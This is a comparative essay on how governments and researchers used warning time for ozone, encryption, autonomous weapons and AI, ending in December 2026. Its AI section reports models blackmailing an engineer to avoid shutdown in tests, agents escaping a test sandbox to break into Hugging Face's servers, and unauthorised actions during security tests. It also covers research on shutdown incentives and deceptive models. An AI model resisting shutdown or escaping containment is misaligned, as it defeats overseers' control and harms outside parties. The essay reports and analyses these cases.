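NIST had the task, the staff and a reputation that led companies in many countries to follow its choices. It did not need other governments to sign an agreement. A browser company and a website can adopt new encryption without waiting for everyone else, and both benefit immediately. No powerful industry stood to lose from the change, whereas CFC producers had feared losses in the 1970s. The patent on RSA had expired in 2000, and the technology companies that supplied the old encryption could also supply its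 replacement.

### Where time was lost

The delays came mostly in deployment, where no single agency was in charge. Organisations that installed the new methods before 2024 would have been relying on an unfinished standard, and some would have chosen Rainbow or SIKE, which were later broken. But they could have prepared by making their systems easy to change. Engineers call this cryptographic agility, and it is close to Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable. In December 2026 the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) was still explaining why it should be part of the migration.

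Signatures are harder to replace than key agreement. Valsorda says the new signature method is far less widely available than the hybrid for agreeing on keys. Replacing only some of the old keys also does little, because a device that still trusts even one of them will accept forged signatures from that key. Valsorda recommends larger RSA keys or P-384 as a stopgap where the new signatures are not ready.

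Hardware is even slower to change. Many devices use a key built into a chip to check that their basic software is genuine, and the NSA warns that the algorithm behind this check may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Some military equipment has to run for decades. A buyer who chose a device with this kind of check in 2020 because quantum computers seemed far away may now have to replace it. US national security systems face a deadline of 1 January 2027 for the NSA's newer algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

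Some of the delay came from giving the work low priority. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now. After finding the weaknesses, they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. A young software company can move faster than a hospital or an army, but even two of the world's most technically capable firms had evidently allowed themselves more time than they needed. NIST also has catching up to do. The June executive order requires it to complete a pilot migration of some of its own systems by the end of 2027, more than three years after it published the standards.

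Soghoian warns that rushed changes can take important systems offline, and fears something like the effort to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. The NSA's first instruction to operators is to list the encryption they use. Making that list required neither a quantum computer nor a finished standard, so organisations could have started when Mosca published his warning in 2015.

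## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks while the weapons arrived

Companies can switch encryption one at a time, but an army becomes weaker if it gives up a useful weapon that its enemies keep. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention in 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. By then armies were already using drones that could find and attack targets partly on their own.

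### What counts as autonomous

Autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* describes them as weapons that need no separate human authorisation for each attack.

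Suppose a soldier sends a drone to patrol a road for two hours and destroy any tank it finds. The soldier will not see the tank before the drone strikes it. The drone is autonomous under the second definition. Whether it is autonomous under the first depends on whether the soldier's instructions count as intervention.

Both definitions also cover some old weapons that few governments want to ban. For decades, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a person would react too slowly. A treaty has to distinguish these guns from drones that hunt people. The two differ in what they attack, where, and how long they operate unsupervised, which an inspector could not learn by taking the weapon apart.

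### Thirteen years in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols contain the rules for particular weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They adopted their most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, in 2003.

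The campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a preventive ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The following spring Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, asked governments to stop developing them until they had agreed on rules. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss the weapons. They held informal meetings for three years and then set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in 2017.

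In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that governments should check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The principles are not binding, and much of their content restates existing obligations. A review conference in 2021 ended without a decision to negotiate. In 2023 the members asked the experts to formulate elements of an instrument in time for the 2026 review conference, but again left its legal force open.

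António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that a majority of countries supported the experts' draft text in early September, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. The experts eventually adopted a much weaker report.

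The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank over its last two days. He works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but his account is unusually detailed:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in brackets, meaning that someone objected to them.
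3. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer required the result to be a treaty.
4. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the first had become "elaborate" and the second had gone.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The new task is a small advance, because the experts were previously asked only for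 elements of an instrument. But Russia and the United States can each still veto a binding result, as they could in 2013.

### What the governments want

The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. It argues that international humanitarian law, the existing law on how armies may fight, already covers these weapons, and that each country should apply it through its own controls. In earlier talks, American officials also argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve each strike. The US position hardened during 2026, a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin, and Washington formally approached at least six countries for support.

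Russia also thinks existing law is enough. In a 2024 paper cited by Jurist, Russia argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework. In 2017 it had told the experts that the lack of working examples was a major problem for the discussion, and that past bans on future weapons were a poor guide to such a broad and poorly understood class. This was the early half of the Collingridge dilemma and a reasonable point at the time, but Russia did not become more willing to negotiate once working examples existed.

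China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In 2018 it said it favoured prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a working paper that year, it described these as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn in ways their makers did not expect. Hardly any military would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little. China later proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones.

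Seven countries have pressed hardest for a binding protocol: Brazil, Mexico and Panama in Latin America, Austria, Belgium and Ireland in Europe, and New Zealand. They argue that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

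Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. In October 2026 a group of 50 countries called for a strict negotiating mandate, while the ICRC counted more than 70 in favour of starting negotiations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting in *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher figure, but Jurist explains that the campaign's count includes countries that are only open to negotiating such an instrument.

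Support was widest in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where 163 countries voted on 29 October for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be binding, so the vote overstates support for a treaty.

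### How autonomous the weapons are

Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). "AI-assisted" is a broad term that includes software that only suggests a target to an officer.

In Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which gives engineers a strong reason to add autonomy. One common solution is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and the drone locks on and flies the last stretch by itself, even if the link fails. A person still chooses the target. Letting the drone search for a target after it loses contact goes further, but it may be a small technical step because the software for recognising vehicles and steering into them is much the same in both cases.

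The best-known claim of full autonomy comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces there had used weapons in 2020, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen a target by itself in that fighting or killed anyone that way.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists as saying that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, but not on a wide scale. Activists have good reason to stress how far the technology has spread, so their admission that its use is still limited carries some weight. The isolated cases are harder to confirm, because a drone's wreckage does not show whether a person approved the strike, manufacturers often exaggerate what their products can do,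 and armies rarely publish the settings they use. The evidence supports the claims that partial autonomy is widespread and that some weapons are capable of full autonomy, but not the claim that armies routinely let machines choose whom to kill.

The date at which these weapons could do serious harm is therefore disputed. If partial autonomy counts, that date came by the early 2020s, and governments had somewhat less than ten years from the first warnings. If only routine use of full autonomy counts, they may still have some time, though probably not much.

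Meanwhile, governments are organising to use more of these weapons. In a speech on 30 September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to help the armed forces adopt autonomous and robotic equipment faster. He said Ukraine had shown the need for a system that adapts quickly, and he wants front-line troops, engineers and entrepreneurs to improve weapons together in fast cycles (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Constant redesign could make the legal checks in the 2019 principles harder, since a weapon that lawyers approved may have different software a month later.

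A Pentagon memo dated 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the start date for the Autonomous Warfare Command. The Pentagon planned to nominate a four-star commander by 7 January. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo, quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command should therefore be running while diplomats in Geneva are still drafting. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems at scale, many of them remotely piloted, so its creation does not prove that the United States plans to remove people from targeting decisions. But it will give part of the US military a budget, careers and suppliers that depend on autonomy, and this is usually how a technology starts to become entrenched.

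### Why governments banned blinding lasers

Members of the same convention have already banned one type of weapon in advance. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986, and the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and soldiers to study it. In October 1995 the convention's members adopted a protocol that prohibits using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It came into force in 1998.

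Governments acted just in time. The US army was developing a portable laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company had started offering one for sale, but no army had used such weapons on any scale. The American government had resisted a ban and changed its policy only weeks before the conference agreed on the text.

Consensus rules cannot be the whole reason for the failure on autonomous weapons, because the laser protocol passed under the same rules. The convention had far fewer members then, relations between Washington and Moscow were much better, and the weapons were very different.

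| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low, since soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy | High, since the weapons keep working under jamming and one person can direct many |
| Definition | One type of device with one intended injury | A matter of degree, which software can change |
| Public revulsion | Strong | Strong in polls |
| Use before a rule | Almost none | Partial autonomy already common |

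The laser ban required armies to give up little. They can still use lasers to measure distances and disable enemy sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. The drafters could define the banned weapon by what it was designed to do, but no equally simple test exists for autonomy.

Public revulsion does not explain the difference. In a poll published in October 2026, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, so the figure may be too high. But Løvold notes that earlier polling in 28 countries also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons.

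Definition and military value are harder to separate, since a government may refuse to negotiate because it cannot tell which of its weapons a rule would cover. The events of 21 November suggest that military value mattered more. A delegation worried only about definitions could have agreed to negotiate and then argued for a narrow one, much as China has. Russia reportedly refused even to let the text mention prohibitions or restrictions, before anyone had agreed what they would apply to. A narrow rule would also be hard to enforce between rivals. If a country can make a supervised drone unsupervised by changing a setting, its rivals cannot be sure that it is keeping its promise.

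### What the years produced

The talks produced a shared vocabulary, the 2019 principles and several drafts of possible rules. Many governments now accept a two-part approach that would prohibit weapons nobody can use lawfully and regulate the others. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for that resolution, in which the Assembly mainly asked for a report, but voted against the 2026 call for negotiations.

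These are real results, and a future treaty would probably draw on them. But there is no binding rule specific to autonomous weapons, no agreed definition, and no body that can inspect a weapon or investigate a strike. The talks have lasted longer than the nine years between the first proposal on blinding lasers and a protocol.

The diplomats had enough time to draft a protocol, but they lacked permission to start. Brazil and its six partners had proposed to draft one in 25 days of negotiation during 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject suggested 30 days over two years. Even if the work took three times as long as either proposal allowed, it would have fitted easily into the time since 2013. After the conference Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy". This is the pacing problem, which fits the dates but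 is a poor explanation of what happened.

If Human Rights Watch had published its warning in 2018 instead of 2012, governments would have held fewer meetings and perhaps have had no guiding principles by 2026, but they would hardly have been further from a treaty. They could have made better use of the early years. Before the war in Ukraine, no large army depended on these weapons, so armies would have had less to give up under a narrow rule against machines that hunt people. Even then, the United States and Russia considered a treaty premature.

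Supporters could now take the negotiations outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and many countries gave up those weapons as a result. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

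## Artificial intelligence: what was done with the years so far

Warnings about AI as a whole are older and vaguer than those about autonomous weapons, and the most serious ones are about machines that act against their builders' wishes. To prevent this, researchers work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

### Three possible starting dates

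In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that people would then need to invent nothing more, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He had finished a first draft by April 1963, according to a note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

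That proviso is a warning, but Good hardly meant the paper as one. He opened it by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought someone would probably build it before 2000, a forecast that SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* lists among the failures. A government official who read the paper in 1965 would not have known what to prepare.

In his book on the danger, *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a very capable machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off, because both would help it reach that goal. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", with a list of research problems. Many leading AI researchers signed the letter. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer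 it announced grants for 37 projects.

The 2015 letter is the most useful starting point, because by then experts in the field had endorsed the warning and said what work they wanted. Starting with Good makes the record look very poor, because very little happened for the next half century. Someone who thinks nobody could study the problem properly before powerful language models existed would start around 2020 and judge the record much more kindly.

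People also disagree about when the lead time ends. In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into an outside company without anyone telling them to. The harm was real but limited, and nobody has yet lost control of AI on the scale that Bostrom feared. The eleven years from 2015 to the break-in divide naturally at November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and concern about the subject spread beyond specialists.

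### From human feedback to ChatGPT

The clearest technical success of the earlier period is training from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to teach a machine tasks that nobody could easily write down as a formula. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score, r, that predicted the person's choice:

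P(person prefers clip 1) = e^(r₁) ÷ (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If two clips score 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first about 73% of the time. The robot then practised whatever earned high scores. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

Early in 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model, which is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text. Human raters preferred answers from a version trained with the method to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way.

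Safety researchers' work on training language models with human feedback counts as a use of lead time, but it also made the models much easier to sell. The researchers thus helped to start the commercial race that now leaves them short of time. Companies would probably have found the method anyway, because it is simple, but they would have had less experience with it when they needed it.

### Theory from before language models

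Much other early work found little direct use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, studied idealised agents that choose whatever action maximises a number called utility. In 2015 its researchers and a co-author at Oxford examined how to make such an agent let people shut it down with a button. An agent that gets no utility once it is off has a reason to disable the button. The designer can add exactly as much utility as the agent would lose by being shut down, but then the agent is indifferent to the button and has no reason to keep it working. None of the solutions the researchers considered met all their requirements.

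Developers could not simply apply this to ChatGPT, because they shape a language model's behaviour with examples and ratings rather than by writing down a utility function.

Defenders of the theoretical work reply that it was meant for more capable systems than today's. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a related position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. If he is right, the theory's usefulness today is a poor test of its value. But nobody can check that defence yet, just as nobody could check the Foresight Institute's guidelines for assemblers.

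A better defence of the theoretical work is that it helped experimenters decide what to look for. In 2019 Hubinger and others described how an AI might behave well in training only to avoid correction, and he later helped build deliberately deceptive models for researchers to study. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, and some did. Experimenters might have thought of this test without the 2015 paper, since science fiction often features machines that refuse to be turned off. But the theorists had explained why the behaviour might arise without anyone intending it.

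Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, falls somewhere between these two. Eleven months before ChatGPT was released, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out parts of how very small language models operate, with at most two layers compared with GPT-3's 96. They identified "induction heads", components that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word after it will come next again.

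The founders of this research hoped to scale it up to a full understanding of large models. That has not happened, and two leading teams have changed course. In December 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help within 18 months. His team now investigates why models misbehave and looks for signs of misbehaviour that do not appear in a model's written reasoning. The early research supplied people and tools for the newer work.

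### How well alignment training works in 2026

Training with human feedback also needed fixing once companies began selling agents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the blackmail by Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. That had been enough for a chatbot, but it did not prepare the models to act on their own with access to email and other tools.

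Researchers tried several remedies on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training material | Result |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | Misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3%, or 1% with nearly three times as much text |
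| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | About as good as the best result above, with 1/28 of the text |

The last result is the most encouraging because the model had to apply what it had learned to a different kind of situation. In those conversations, the person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In a separate experiment, combining documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should act) with stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

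Anthropic had already used these methods to update its safety training when its newer models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In December Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

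Lindsey's findings are compatible with those of Kutasov's team, which also found that training a model on the test situation improved its score there but not on separate audits. Developers now know more about which methods transfer better, but they still cannot reliably predict how a model will behave in a situation they did not think to test.

### Binding rules and voluntary ones

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. As Collingridge would have expected, it missed the technology that soon mattered most, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, before the final law was published in July 2024. But the proposal gave them a bill to amend, and a government starting from nothing in 2023 would probably have finished later.

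The Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models that August. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In mid-2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that in May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies to develop them. The bodies missed the deadline of April 2025, and then an extended one in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU merely "bought (itself) more time" without fixing the law. She objects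 that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who wants stricter rules may disagree with her about what needs fixing, but the missed deadlines are a problem on either view.

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in the same week of November 2023, and other countries followed. These are full institutions, with staff who test models. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, has proved useful. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. But the institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

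American policy is harder to classify. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any intention to license models. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the combination a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department's action had legal force, but it used powers meant for controlling exports, and companies cannot learn from it what a safe model would have to look like.

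In September 2026, 20 governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen 2026, in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter (December 2026).

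| Measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Enacted, but postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California law on the most advanced models, signed September 2025 | Binding: developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| US export-control action against Anthropic | Binding while it lasted, under older law |
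| US framework for access before release | Voluntary |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Declaration |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal |

Most of the binding rules require companies to assess, document or report something. None of those in the table sets a technical test that an AI agent must pass before a company runs it.

### The six months after the pause letter

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. No major developer agreed to it. Musk, who signed the letter, set up a new AI company, xAI, the same month and announced it in July. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April to move faster.

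Even so, governments had something close to the six months the letter requested, at least as far as released models were concerned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, and no company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 before the six months were up.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks under existing privacy law. Britain set up a £100 million taskforce, which became its AI Safety Institute in November. In June the European Parliament voted to add duties for general-purpose models to its version of the AI Act. In July seven American companies made voluntary promises at the White House about testing and security. China went furthest, with binding rules for public generative AI services that took effect in August.

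The letter probably deserves little of the credit. China published its draft within three weeks of the letter, too soon for the letter to have prompted it, and the EU was already amending its bill. ChatGPT had put AI on governments' agendas. The letter did help make the extreme risks a respectable subject for politicians, though that effect is hard to measure.

The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter also lacked the small field and planned meeting that helped the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA succeed. The letter asked competing companies to write shared safety protocols, but named nobody to convene them and had no funder who could enforce the result. An agreed pause might have produced those protocols, but six months would not have been enough for most legislation. The EU needed until December just to reach a political deal on a bill that was already two years old.

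### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 looks like a textbook focusing event. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox, a supposedly isolated computing environment. They escaped and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

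Researchers had tried to create a scare like this in the laboratory. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the blackmail test was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The test got plenty of attention, but politicians reacted much faster to the real break-in.

OpenAI disclosed the hack on 21 July. Two days later Baeza Garcia (2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*) reported a bill in Congress that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on advanced AI (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared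 Committee this Summer*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

On 9 September, California's governor signed two laws that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. But legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the break-in can at most have helped them pass.

Companies and courts were more active. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the month's events. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI matched the commitment. (Anthropic later delayed training its next model.) Four subscribers then sued the companies, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable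 models, and three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by November. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Other events besides the Hugging Face break-in contributed to all this. OpenAI's pause followed news that its agents had also entered government websites. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning publicly that companies were "gambling with our lives". LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that his resignation was the main motive for one bipartisan Senate bill. The break-in made later incidents and warnings more newsworthy, and it might not have had the same effect without them.

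Federal officials have so far mostly gathered information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, demanded documents on the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, and a new "Super Intelligence Force" promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The lawsuits could have more effect. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. On 16 November California sued as well, calling the company's conduct a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and take any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem, and that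 since July it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating after the attack, which it calls "entirely foreseeable". Both cases support Dickinson's view that general law can reach new technology, although neither has produced a ruling that settles the matter.

By early December, four and a half months after the disclosure, the break-in had contributed to lawsuits, investigations and changes inside companies, but to no new federal statute. Four and a half months is too soon to call the response a failure. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole, and China took more than two years to make implanting edited embryos a crime.

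Political conditions also changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. In an exit poll cited in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though many of them may have been thinking of a data centre near their homes rather than runaway agents. Any new law would need either the signature of the president, who dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, or enough votes to override his veto.

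### What fewer years would have changed

If ChatGPT had appeared in early 2017, developers would have had no published method for training it from human feedback, hardly any interpretability research on this kind of model, and no European bill to amend. The years from 2017 to 2022 therefore made a difference, mainly in technical research. The half-century after Good's paper made much less difference. A few people kept discussing his idea, and Bostrom built on it, but little would have been lost if the discussion had begun in 2000.

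The years since ChatGPT have been the most productive. If the break-in had happened in July 2024, the EU's duties for general-purpose models would not yet have applied, California would have had no law requiring developers to report serious incidents, and Britain's institute would have been less than a year old. Anthropic would not yet have known that safety training based on conversations leaves gaps in an agent's behaviour, because it learned this from agents that misbehaved.

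## What separates the cases where time was used from those where it was not

AI and ozone-depleting chemicals both had about eleven years between a usable warning and the first notable harm. The table compares all eight cases. It lists cloning and embryo editing separately because their lead times differ so much.

| Case | Lead time | What people produced | Legal force | Trigger | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
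| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 11 years to the Antarctic hole, about 75 to severe worldwide loss | Montreal Protocol, substitutes | Binding | The hole, and DuPont's change of side | Too late for the hole, decades early for the rest |
| Recombinant DNA | Months, as far as anyone knew in 1974 | NIH guidelines, biosafety committees | Condition of funding; binding in some towns | A conference talk | Yes for accidents, no for weapons |
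| Human cloning | 29 years so far | About 46 national bans, a UN declaration | Bans binding, declaration not | Dolly the sheep | Yes |
| Embryo editing | 3 years | Scientists' statement, US bar on trials, rules elsewhere | Binding in some countries, with gaps | Experiments on human embryos | No |
| Nanotechnology | 22 years so far for nanomaterials, 40 for assemblers | Toxicology, EU rules | Binding in the EU | Gradual evidence from animals | Unknown |
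| Geoengineering | 30 years so far | Research, voluntary principles, an amendment on the sea | Almost none in force | Crutzen's essay; iron dumping | Harm still ahead |
| Quantum-safe encryption | 32 years so far | Tested standards | Binding deadlines for US agencies | Shor's algorithm | Standards yes, migration unfinished |
| Autonomous weapons | Under 10 years, if partial autonomy counts | Eleven principles, a mandate to draft | None | A campaign for a ban | No |
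| Artificial intelligence | 11 years to a first, limited harm | Training methods, EU AI Act, testing institutes | Partly binding | Mostly ChatGPT | Partly |

The length of the lead time is a poor predictor of the outcome. Encryption and geoengineering have both had about thirty years, but cryptographers now have tested standards while governments have no binding international rule on who may cool the planet. Biologists thought they had hardly any time, yet they had working rules within three years of the first published warning.

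The comparison is rough because several of these periods have not ended and some of the end dates are disputed. Good preparation can also lengthen the lead time. If national bans helped prevent the birth of a cloned child, for example, they account for some of cloning's 29 years. This effect should make long lead times look more useful than they are, yet the comparison shows no link between longer lead times and better preparation, although nine cases are too few to rule out a weak one.

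### Five explanations

Five other differences might explain the results. Some of the entries below are judgement calls.

| Case | Focusing event | Substitute that some firms gain from | Few actors | Authority with a task and a date | Way to check a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cloning and embryo editing | Yes | No | Partly | Only within countries | No |
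| Nanotechnology | No | Partly | No | Task, but no firm date | Yes |
| Geoengineering | Partly | No | Yes, until recently | Only at sea | No |
| Encryption | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Partly | No | No, but two can block | Yes, without power | No |
| AI | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

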